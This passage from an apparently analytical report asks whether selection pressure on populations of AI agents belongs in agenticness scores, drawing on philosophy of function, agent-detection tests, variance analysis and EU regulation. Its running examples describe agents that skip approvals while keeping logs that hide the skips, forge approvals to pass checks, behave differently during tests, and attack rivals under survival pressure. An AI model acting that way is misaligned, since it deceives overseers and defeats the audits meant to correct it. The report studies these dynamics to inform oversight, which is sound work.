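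Suppose a company makes extra copies of its fastest agents and deletes any agent whose log shows a skipped approval. A chance rewording of one agent's instructions leads it to log only its results. This agent saves time by skipping approvals, its log never shows that it skipped them, and after many rounds most of the company's agents are its descendants. By Neander's reasoning, skipping approvals now has the function of saving time, and the short logs have the function of avoiding deletion. No agent has to know that the check exists, just as the agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market didn't know the prices.

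A second company has no check but pays for every word its agents log. The same prompt spreads there because short logs cost less. Short logs would also hide a skipped approval, but that effect never helped an agent survive, so it isn't their function. The agents in the two companies could be identical word for word, so an inspector would need records of which agents each company deleted or copied, and why, to tell the functions apart. The difference matters in practice because ending the charge for words would remove the advantage of short logs in the second company but not in the first.

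### From functions to goals

A heart has a function but no goals, so a theory of functions needs a further step to become a theory of agents. The encyclopedia describes teleological theories in which what a state inside a system represents depends on the functions of whatever produces or uses that state. Millikan treats desires this way. A desire for water has the function of helping the animal get water, whether by walking to a river or by digging.

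By this standard, the agent with short logs has no goal of escaping removal, only a habit that happens to work against one check. It would have the goal if an internal state steered it towards whatever worked, such as short logs under one check and good behaviour during a test under another, and if its ancestors had survived because of that state. So even on these theories, a goal requires the ability to pursue something flexibly as well as a history of selection. Agenticness schemes already try to measure that ability.

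Millikan also allows for goals that no ancestor had. If a chameleon lies on a carpet whose pattern no chameleon has ever met, its new skin colours still have the function of matching that carpet, because its colour-changing mechanism has the function of matching whatever the animal is lying on. Similarly, a language model trained to follow instructions could have the goal of booking a particular flight, even though nobody ever copied an agent because it booked that flight. Such a goal would come from selection during training, not from competition among finished agents.

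### A duplicate with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and turning it, by chance, into a physical duplicate of himself. This duplicate, Swampman, talks to Davidson's friends and seems to plan his dinner, but selection did not shape him. If he has thoughts and goals, then thoughts and goals don't require a history of selection.

Richmond's *What Really Lives in the Swamp* describes a reply that many philosophers consider conclusive. Science needs what Millikan calls real kinds, whose members resemble one another for a good reason, so that what researchers learn about some reliably holds for the rest. Human hearts are alike because they have a common ancestry. Swampman is like a human only by coincidence, so he doesn't belong to the same kind, and Millikan denies that he represents anything.

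Papineau, in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, defends teleosemantics as a scientific reduction, comparable to the discovery that water is H2O. Chemists didn't test that discovery against people's intuitions about imaginary liquids, and Papineau doesn't regard Swampman as even the start of an objection. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, thinks it is a mistake to dismiss Swampman as fictional, and offers a similar argument that doesn't need an imaginary creature.

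Software provides a fairly close case without a miracle. The first agent with short logs got them through a chance rewording. Its descendant a hundred generations later may have the same prompt and run on the same model. On Neander's account, the short logs have the function of escaping removal in the descendant but not in the founder, although they would hide the same skipped approvals from the same check in both. The case isn't a full Swampman, since training shaped the model that both agents use. But the appeal to real kinds is weak here, because the descendant resembles the founder as a result of being copied from it. Anything an inspector learns about the descendant's behavior will hold for the founder too.

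The main rival view is that a system's present organisation is enough to make it an agent. Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, explain agency through hierarchical structure and the control it gives a system over itself. There is a related disagreement about functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* contrasts backward-looking accounts, such as Neander's, with forward-looking ones, on which a trait's function depends on the effects it is disposed to have. On a forward-looking account, the founder's short logs could have their function from the first day.

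A forum post, *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, tries to keep a version of teleosemantics while allowing that Swampman has meaningful thoughts. It argues that his thoughts are easy to understand as optimised to match the world, much as a chess grandmaster's moves are explained by a desire to win. This seems sensible, but it makes meaning depend on whether the explanation is useful and very little on ancestry.

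An AI agent's present organisation seems to be a better guide to what it will do than its selection history. That history is more useful for explaining why so many agents share a habit and what would make the habit rarer.

### Why stronger selection doesn't add agency

Even if a history of selection is necessary for goals, stronger selection pressure doesn't make a system more of an agent. Suppose agents with short logs start as 5% of a population and leave 1.1 copies per round for every copy that other agents leave. They pass 99% of the population after 80 rounds, but would do so after 11 if they left two copies for every one. The agents at the end could have identical prompts in both cases, and their short logs would have the same function.

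Once every agent has short logs, selection on log length stops, but on most backward-looking accounts of function, short logs keep their function. Godfrey-Smith argued in 1994 that functions depend on selection in the recent past, so a trait can lose its function if selection no longer maintains it. Even on his account, selection determines whether the trait has a function, but how agentic a system is doesn't vary with selection pressure.

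Strong selection can also remove abilities. The parasites in Tierra spread faster once they had lost their copying code, but they could no longer reproduce without a host.

### A test for agents

A test of whether a population could be an agent can't assume a brain or a body. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water, but it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that learned its customers had become more sensitive to price would probably change its price.

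Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 30%. If someone swaps the odds for the cheese and the mouse can learn about it, the mouse should start choosing left.

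The experimenter treats the mouse's rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese as settings. If the mouse's rule changes when the odds change, that suggests the mouse is an agent. To confirm this, the experimenter makes the mouse's choices have no effect on anything, then changes the odds again. If the rule no longer responds, the mouse had been responding because of what its choices achieved. The experimenter can also distinguish goals from means by making the mouse's position no longer affect whether it gets the cheese. The mouse then stops adapting to the ice, which shows that being in a particular square was only a means.

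A thermostat fails this test on its own, because it would carry on as before if someone changed the heater to cool the room. But designers who knew about the change would probably have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. For the same reason, they count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy it produces. They argue that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

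### One fixed agent and an evolving population

If a company starts deleting agents that skip approvals, an agent that skips them and has a fixed prompt will keep doing so if nothing tells it about the change. It fails the test with respect to its own survival but may still pass with respect to its task, because a language-model agent that reads that a file has moved can look for it elsewhere, even though its weights are fixed. Such agents are therefore harder to classify than a policy that can't respond to news of a change.

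A population can pass a test for agency that its individual agents fail, because its overall behaviour can change when the same action has different effects. In the earlier example of careful and evasive agents, evasion spread when skipping approvals led to extra copies and declined when audits meant it led to fewer.

However, the population passes the test only while its members differ. If every agent is evasive and copies are exact, audits can't make the average agent more careful. With 0.9 copies per agent, the population shrinks by 10% a round.

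If managers decide which agents to copy, the test may have detected the managers' agency rather than the population's. The mix of agents changes because the managers respond to results, just as the thermostat's designers would have responded to a different heater. The result is stronger evidence about the population itself if an automatic rule does the copying and nobody adjusts it.

It is also hard to say what goal the population would have. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method works assumes that every agent chooses what best serves its goal. In the example of sharers and hoarders, a team of only sharers leaves three copies per member and a team of only hoarders leaves one and a half, but selection inside a team favours hoarding. If a team were an agent trying to grow, it wouldn't keep moving towards half its growth rate. Saying that its goal is to contain whichever kind leaves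 more copies than its teammates only redescribes what selection does.

Even a clear positive result wouldn't show that the population was one agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss a game in which a human and a robot share a goal, and their method wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They hope later work will correct this.

### Choosing a frame

The experimenter's choice of variables also affects whether the method finds an agent. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" estimates how much reward each will bring. A detailed model of this system contains two agents with different goals, and a coarser model contains one. Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate.

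Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this to agency in general. They start from four conditions. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and they call the set of choices a reference frame. For the company with evasive agents, two possible frames look like this:

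| Condition | Frame around one evasive agent | Frame around the population and its copying rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Its prompt, model and memory | All the agents, plus the rule for copying and deleting them |
| Source of action | It skips approvals itself, but others copy or delete it | Copying and deletion happen inside it |
| Goal | Finishing its task | Containing more of whatever gets copied, if that counts as a goal |
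| Adaptation | Changes of plan during a task | Changes in its mix over many rounds |

A population's weakest claim to being an agent is that it has a goal. Abel and colleagues point out that we could say a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20° has the goal of 20°, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. Excluding such cases requires a further principle about which goals are meaningful. They offer a philosophical argument, not a formal proof, and leave open how to choose a frame of reference.

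Frame-dependence therefore allows someone to call a population an agent but gives them no reason to. With a sufficiently generous frame, they could call the rock an agent too. One principle Abel and colleagues suggest for choosing frames is how well they help to predict or explain, so the case for treating evolution as an agent has to rest on what this would help people understand.

### Evolution as a kind of learning

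Some of the strongest support comes from the similarity between evolution and learning. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) argue in *Evolutionary Connectionism* that the two can work in equivalent ways. In a simple neural network, the connection between two units can grow stronger whenever both are active, so the network comes to reproduce earlier combinations. Genes also affect one another's activity, and if selection repeatedly favours two traits together, it can favour mutations that link the genes behind them. Later mutations will then tend to change both traits together, in a combination that was useful in the past.

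A familiar objection is that selection has no foresight. *How evolution learns to generalise* points out that learning systems don't see into the future either. They make useful predictions by generalising from experience, which works when the future shares some structure with the past. A population of AI agents might do something similar. If customers had often switched between wanting long, careful answers and short, cheap ones, selection could favour prompts in which changing a single word changed both the length of the answers and the care taken over them. The population would then adapt faster the next time customers switched.

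This kind of learning needs no intentions, as Watson and colleagues emphasise. They also deny treating ecosystems as units of selection. Watson (2023) later argued that, even on a modest notion of agency, a whole system can have more agency than its parts combined. That makes the relations between the parts important, but the agents in the arithmetic market had almost no relations with one another.

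*A Variational Synthesis of Evolutionary and Developmental Dynamics* uses one mathematical framework both for natural selection over generations and for the selection of actions within a lifetime. This is only weak evidence that the two are the same kind of thing, because one equation can describe very different things, such as a gently swinging pendulum and certain electrical circuits.

Selection may not even be the source of the learning. *Natural Induction* describes networks whose connections give way slightly under strain. Repeated disturbances can make such a network better at settling into good arrangements, although nothing in it reproduces or dies. When evolution acts on such a network, the paper attributes the ability to learn to the network's dynamics and says it may be wrong to credit natural selection.

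### Okasha's two kinds of agent talk

In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating the products of selection as agents and treating selection itself as one. A biologist who says that a cactus grows spines to protect itself is treating the cactus as an agent, while someone who says that Mother Nature chose the spines is treating selection as one. According to Wilson's review of the book, Okasha thinks that treating the products as agents is often justified, but that treating selection as an agent often goes too far and causes confusion. Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees that treating selection as an agent probably does more harm than good, because it has often led people to think that evolution aims at something. He notes that the philosopher Hannah Rubin has defended the practice.

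Okasha also requires unity of purpose. An organism counts as agent-like only if its traits evolved because they contributed to a single overall goal, its own fitness. In some flowering plants, mitochondrial genes cause male sterility by stopping the plant from producing pollen. Plants usually pass on mitochondria through seeds, not pollen, so these genes can spread at the expense of the plant's other genes. Okasha concludes that male sterility isn't a goal of the plant, although biologists can treat it as a goal of the mitochondrial genes.

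A company's whole population of agents has much less unity than the plant, because careful and evasive agents spread at each other's expense. A single lineage has more unity, since its traits spread by helping the same line of agents, but it loses that unity when it produces variants that compete with one another. Its purpose would also only be to leave more copies than other lineages. Wilson similarly objects that genes have only the "purpose" of outcompeting rival genes, which seems too limited to justify much talk of agency.

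Wilson doubts that unity is all-or-nothing. People have conflicting desires but are still agents, and probably no organism has traits that all serve one goal. If he is right, a population could have some unity, and more if its members depended on one another. Okasha accepts groups as agents only when they resemble superorganisms, colonies so integrated that they function like one organism, and a market of competing AI agents is far less integrated than that.

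In a reply to Okasha, Gardner (2019) argues that biologists should judge the concept of agency by its usefulness. People solve some logical problems far more easily when the problems involve agents with goals, and he thinks biologists benefit in the same way when they treat organisms as agents. Someone who imagined that the digital organisms in Avida were trying to look slow in a test would correctly expect them to replicate faster outside it. The same standard counts against treating selection as an agent, because anyone who thought selection was trying to produce evasive agents might wrongly expect it to prepare for a test that hadn't started.

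If a company tells its agents that audits will start next month, an agent that understands the message can change its behaviour today, but selection can't favour careful agents because of the audits until the audits, or people's preparations for them, affect which agents get copied. Selection also can't plan a route through a bad intermediate stage. Suppose an agent can beat a new check only by both hiding a step and forging an approval, and doing only one gets it deleted. An agent that plans can do both at once. Without planning, both tricks have to appear together by chance. If each appears independently in one rewording in 100, both appear in only one in 10,000.

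Kenton and colleagues begin with the idea that an agent acts because it expects a certain outcome, but their test doesn't measure expectations, and the mouse in their example could pass by trial and error. A population can pass in the same way even if nothing in it represents the outcome. It is reasonable to call this adaptation, but calling it agency adds little and makes people more likely to expect planning where there is none.

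### Who would be responsible

Short logs can have the function of escaping removal even if no agent meant to hide anything, so the function alone doesn't justify blaming an agent. But it also doesn't excuse an agent that plans to deceive. Courts convict people of assault even though selection helped shape human tempers.

The history is a reason to examine whoever set the rules for copying. A company might truthfully say that it never designed its agents to evade a check, even though its own copying and deleting gave the short logs that function. How much the company is to blame would depend on whether it knew what it was selecting for, or could have found out by reading a sample of full records.

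Treating the population as the agent could give people an excuse to blame the market. Holding someone responsible normally involves asking them to explain themselves and expecting them to behave better because they understand what they did wrong. A population can't explain itself or understand what it did wrong. Audits may reduce the share of evasive agents, but that doesn't make the population responsible, just as weeding a flower bed doesn't make the bed responsible. An open market also fails List and Pettit's conditions for a group agent, whereas a company that meets them can answer for its agents in court.

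Passing the test in *Discovering Agents* isn't enough to make something responsible, since the mouse passes it. But the point about thermostats is a reason to look beyond a fixed system to the process that created it. In a breeder scenario, that process includes the people who set the criteria for copying. In an ecosystem scenario nobody sets them, and responsibility would fall on the people who released the agents, or who host them and could stop the copying, depending on how much each could have foreseen and prevented.

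## Where the views part and what would settle the question

Two people could agree about every copy, audit and deletion in the company with careful and evasive agents and still disagree about whether selection belongs on a scorecard for agenticness. An experiment could settle part of the question, such as how much changing the environment alters an agent's success. The rest depends on what the scorecard is for and what kind of thing it describes.

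### Measuring agency or forecasting harm

Whether market pressure belongs in an agenticness score depends on what the score is for. A measure of agency should exclude it because it is part of the agent's environment, but a forecast of harm can include anything that helps predict harm. Similarly, a car magazine and an insurer may rate the same car differently without either making a mistake. The magazine measures top speed on a dry track to find out what the car can do, while the insurer wants to predict crashes, so it also asks whether the owner's roads ice over in winter.

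Kasirzadeh and Gabriel aim both to say what agency is and to guide oversight. They call their four dimensions "core constitutive properties" of AI agency, and they grade autonomy so that regulators can match oversight to the system. These aims are compatible as long as more agentic systems are also more dangerous. But selection could make a population of simple email sorters steadily worse at reporting errors, and so more dangerous, while every sorter still scored low on all four dimensions.

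Chan and colleagues set a looser standard, requiring only that a characteristic tend to increase a system's agency. Selection might meet it, because if competition pushes companies to give agents more freedom, as Hendrycks expects, strong selection would usually accompany more agentic systems. But selection would then be a cause of agenticness, and a score that added selection to autonomy would count the same freedom twice.

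### What counts as the system

People also disagree about what counts as the evolving system. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole trained models and their lineages as the units that evolve, and training within one model as that model's development. By that standard, the arithmetic market had no variation, because its twenty agents all ran on one model.

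In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) define an agent as a model together with its harness, the software that controls what the model sees, how its actions take effect and when it stops. The harness includes the instructions, so one model with twenty different prompts counts as twenty agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) draws a wider boundary that also includes the environment and whoever delegates authority to the system.

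On this widest definition, a system contains the source of its own selection pressure, so scoring the system for that pressure is no longer a category mistake. But an agent that moves from one company to another then becomes part of a different system, so an assessor could no longer ask how the same system would fare in two environments, which is often what a buyer wants to know.

### Four tests for a dimension

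The agenticness schemes list dimensions but give no general rule for adding one. The four tests below are this report's own proposal. A feature is a dimension of agenticness for some kind of system only if:

1. **Bearer:** the system itself has the feature, and not just its surroundings or some larger whole.
2. **Degrees:** a system can have more or less of it.
3. **Same setting:** two systems in the same setting, with the same permissions, can differ in it.
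4. **More agency:** other things being equal, a system with more of it is more of an agent.

A feature can pass the same-setting test without being intrinsic. Efficacy passes, because two agents with access to the same forklift may differ in how much they can do with it. The test excludes features that describe only the setting, such as how often a company holds audits.

| Candidate | Bearer | Degrees | Same setting | More agency |
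|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection pressure | Fails for one agent; a population and its environment have it | Passes | Fails; agents in one population share it | Fails |
| Fitness | Passes, if the score names the environment | Passes | Passes; 1.1 copies against 1.0 | Fails; chain letters can have plenty |
| Capacity to be copied with changes | Passes in part; it also depends on who makes the copies | Passes | Passes | Fails; computer viruses have it |
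| Capacity to shape selection | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the score counts skill and not access |
| Competition inside a group | Passes only on a scorecard for groups | Passes | Passes; two firms in one market can have different rules | Fails |

Fitness passes the bearer test only if it is a disposition of the agent. Lo and Zhao offer a possible scale for the capacity to be copied with changes. They define the "reach" of a variant as the most that a single attempt can improve an agent. A full measure would also need to cover how often changes break the agent and how reliably its copies keep those changes.

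A score for an agent's capacity to shape selection should reflect its skill, not just its influence, because even a ten-line script can have a great deal of influence. If a company lets the script delete every agent whose name begins with A, the script selects strongly on names, though it is hardly an agent. A language-model agent with the same permission might show skill by working out which deletions would achieve its goal and adjusting if they didn't.

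Each test has likely opponents. Anyone who takes the widest view of the system will reject the bearer test's contrast between a system and its surroundings. Abel and colleagues would add that the boundary between the two depends on the frame. Anyone who thinks a system either is an agent or isn't will object to the demand for degrees, and Bent would want a system to pass a yes-or-no threshold before anyone graded it.

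Flehmig and colleagues would have to reject the same-setting test, because two agents at the same refuelling site always get the same score for how changeable the site is. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) treats autonomy as depending on self-directedness, self-sufficiency and deployment context. The first two pass the test, but deployment context fails if an assessor scores it separately.

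People who mainly want to forecast harm have no reason to accept the fourth test. Rana and Singh, for instance, want assessors to examine selection pressure because of what it might lead to, whether or not it makes anything more agentic. Without that test, an agent's scorecard could include fitness and perhaps the capacity to be copied, and a group's could include internal competition. Selection pressure would still fail two tests for a single agent.

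### Putting the same agents in two environments

A swap experiment could measure how far an agent's success depends on where it is. The experimenter makes exact duplicates of careful and evasive agents, assigns them at random to a company without audits or a company with them, and counts the successors each agent leaves. With the copy rates used earlier, the results would look like this:

| Copies per round | Without audits | With audits | Average |
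|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Evasive | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

Analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, splits the variation in such a table into parts for the type of agent, the environment, and the interaction between them. The interaction is the variation that remains after accounting for the sum of the average effects of type and environment.

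Both types average 1.0 copies, so the average effect of type is zero. The two environments average 0.05 above and 0.05 below the overall average, so environment contributes 4 × 0.05² = 0.01 to the sum of squares over the four results. Each result also differs by 0.05 from the average for its environment, so the interaction contributes another 0.01. The total variation of 0.02 therefore splits equally between environment and interaction.

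The type of agent matters, because it is the only thing that makes a difference within either company. It would also be wrong to hold the company responsible for half of the outcome. The half credited to the environment comes entirely from the evasive agents, because audits don't change how many copies the careful ones leave.

### Lewontin's warning

Lewontin (1974), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, warned against reading such a split as a division of causes. He was writing about human genetics, where people took high heritability to mean that changing the environment would do little. He observed that when two men build a wall by each laying bricks, counting the bricks shows how much each contributed. But when one man lays all the bricks and his partner only mixes mortar, weighing up the amount of mortar against the amount of brick makes no sense as a measure of their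 shares.

The analysis of variance seems to get round this by asking about differences from the average instead. But the average depends on which agents and environments happen to be in the sample, and so does the split. The following shares all come from the same four copy rates:

| Agents that are evasive | Companies that audit | Type | Environment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
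| 50% | 90% | 47% | 26% | 26% |
| 5% | 50% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

If more companies start to audit, the type of agent goes from explaining none of the variation to explaining nearly half, even though the agents and how audits work stay the same. If evasive agents are rare, the environment seems to matter very little because hardly any agents react to it.

Lewontin allowed one exception. If every type responds by the same amount to a change of environment, the split reflects how the causes work, whatever the mix. The company's agents don't meet this condition, because one type responds to audits and the other doesn't.

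Lewontin thought researchers should study what he called the norm of reaction, which lists the result for each type in each environment. For the company, that is the table of four copy rates. He noted that nobody can draw up such a table for complex human traits, because nobody can test one genotype in many environments. Software is fairly easy to test this way, so anyone who runs a swap experiment should publish the rates and treat the percentages as secondary.

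Lewontin accepted that the analysis of variance can help predict how fast selection will change a population. He dismissed this use as academic for humans, whose genes change far more slowly than their societies. It has more practical value for AI agents, since a company could replace most of its agents within weeks.

Later writers have taken the criticism further. The philosopher Northcott argues that the method measures causal strength poorly and proposes a replacement. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. This complaint also applies to the company, where "with audits" is only a label. An experimenter would learn more by varying how many tasks the auditors check and how many skipped approvals they catch.

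### What real swaps have found

Wang and colleagues swapped the models and harnesses that make up an agent, running five open-weight models in each of five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 8,025 runs. On average across four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and chance differences between repeats for 18%.

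Their results include a case of what Lewontin warned about, in which the models chosen for the comparison determined whether the model or the harness accounted for more variance. In tasks that required agents to find facts in long patient histories, changing the harness produced 0.64 times as much variance as changing the model when all five models were compared. With just the three models that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results, it produced 1.45 times as much.

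Nobody copied or removed agents in that study, so it provides no direct evidence about selection. Pilgrim and colleagues did both, but they didn't move the evolved agents from one market to the other. Their figures suggest that an average agent from the end of either market, starting with 1,000 units, would go bankrupt in its third round in the other. The average agent from the accuracy market wrote 443 tokens per problem, so it would lose 343 units a round at token-market prices. The one from the token market was wrong 90% of the time, so it would lose 350 units a round in the accuracy market.

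Those agents knew nothing about their market, so they would probably behave the same way after the move, but other agents may not. In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), 9% to 14% of language-model agents' actions were attacks when the agents had to compete to survive under moderate pressure, and none were when all of them survived but only some reproduced. The agents had no instructions on how to behave, so much of the difference probably came from how the model reacted to each situation. An evasive agent that learns about audits may likewise stop evading. A swap experiment therefore needs to record what the agents do as well as how many copies they leave.

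The experiment also needs many agents. Suppose chance makes the number of successors per agent vary with a standard deviation of about one. By a rough calculation, the experimenter would then need about 1,600 agents of each kind in the company without audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1.0 and 1.1. Twenty agents would be too few unless the experiment ran for many rounds.

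No swap experiment can show whether copy rates ought to count towards agenticness, because that depends on what people want the score to measure. If they want it to forecast harm, assessors could score several hundred deployments for agenticness, separately record which traits each company's copying favours, and count incidents over the following year. If the records on copying improved the predictions, they would belong in the forecast; otherwise there would be little reason to collect them.

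### Five properties of an evolvable system

Rana and Singh propose something close to that second set of records. In their letter of July 2026, they argue that regulators should ask, "Can this system become a lineage?" An assessor would look for five properties. Rana and Singh give them as a single list, but each has parts in different places:

| Property | In the agent | In the deployment | In the environment |
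|---|---|---|---|
| Replicating or starting new instances by itself | Skill at setting up a working copy | Permission to start copies | Computing power for rent |
| Passing on prompts, memories, tools or code | What the agent saves | What the operator carries over to the next version | Public sites where others can pick it up |
| Ways of producing variation | Rewriting its own prompt or code | Fine-tuning and merging by the developer | Changes that outsiders make to open models |
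| Selection pressures | None | Rewards and benchmarks that the company sets | Customers and rivals |
| Access to browsers, cloud services, robots and so on | Skill at using them | Passwords and permissions | Services that accept AI agents |

Selection pressure is the only property with no entry in the agent column. Rana and Singh include evasion, which is something an agent does, among its sources. But evading a check leads to more copies of an agent only where someone runs the check and removes the agents it catches, so the pressure still comes from outside the agent.

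Sorting the properties also shows who could assess them. A laboratory can test an agent's skills before release, and an auditor can read an operator's permissions. Customers' habits and rivals' behaviour are much harder to document, because no single developer has the data.

Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness as a sign of urgency. In this system, an agent improves its own prompt, helper agents, skills and memory during one unbroken run. The system produces variation and keeps the results, but this would be learning within one agent unless different versions also competed to persist or be copied. A system can therefore show several of the five properties without any selection among agents.

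Rana and Singh's thresholds for release are mostly prohibitions and safeguards. For example, agents must not obtain cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers must be able to revoke each variant and must run shutdown tests specified in advance. None of the thresholds sets a numerical level of selection pressure. Rana and Singh also want developers to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. If those records also showed how many copies each version left and why it was retired, an assessor could calculate the covariance in the Price equation and see which traits were spreading.

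### Sources of risk in the European code

European regulators already separate what a model can do from the conditions around it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers of the most capable models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by other means, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin in August 2026.

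An appendix to the code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists possible sources of systemic risk under three headings:

- **Capabilities** (14 entries), including long-term planning, evading human oversight and self-replication.
- **Propensities** (10 entries), including "power-seeking" and colluding with other AI systems.
- **Affordances and other sources** (13 entries), including access to tools, the level of human oversight, the number of users, the vulnerability of the environment and interactions with other AI systems.

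The code splits autonomy between two of these headings. The ability to operate autonomously is listed as a capability, while the degree of autonomy that people allow appears under the level of human oversight. The European Commission's guidance on AI agents refers developers to entries of both kinds, so regulators can consider an agent and its circumstances together without combining them into one number.

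The list doesn't explicitly include competition or selection among AI systems, but it isn't exhaustive, so a developer could add them. Developers following the code must also gather "model-independent information", such as through market analyses and forecasts of general trends. Evidence about which agents customers keep and copy would fit there.

A bigger obstacle is the legal definition of systemic risk, which covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Selection could make a population of cheap, weak agents more evasive without involving any of those models, in which case the code's duties might not apply. Under recital 110 of the act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But reach here means how widely a model's effects extend at a given time, and it doesn't show which variants are taking over.

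### One score or two records

A single score combining agenticness and the strength of selection would not show a regulator which safeguards a deployment needs. If the regulator rated each from 0 to 5 and added the ratings, an agent that runs a power grid, with no copies and no rivals, might get 5 + 0, and ten thousand simple email sorters under strong selection might get 1 + 4. Both totals are 5, but the grid agent needs tight permissions and close supervision, while the email company needs to change what it rewards. Multiplying the ratings would be worse, since the grid agent would get zero.

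A combined score could also omit the direction of selection. If it measured only strength, the company would score about the same with or without audits, even though the audits make it safer.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) objects to a single score even for agency alone, and recommends separate measures of, for example, whether a system stays within its mandate and how visible its behaviour is. A single number is practical because a regulator can attach a legal threshold to it and a buyer can compare two products at a glance. But regulators could also set a threshold for each of two records, one on what the agent can do and one on what its population's copying rules favour.

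Separate records for an agent and its population can fail to reveal dangers that arise from the combination of the two. Suppose an agent can edit only one log file, but its auditors rely on that file. The agent's record would show little power, and the population's record would show audits favouring careful agents. Someone would have to compare the two records to notice the problem.

Someone other than the developer would also need to keep the records. A developer can assess its own agents, but selection in an open market depends on which agents many companies copy and retire, and they may regard that information as a trade secret. When the European code came out, the experts who had chaired the work on its safety chapter warned that nobody at the EU's AI Office was responsible for monitoring developments at the frontier, and they asked for a foresight unit to do it. Such a unit could also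 track which kinds of agent were spreading, but only if companies had to report how many of each they ran.
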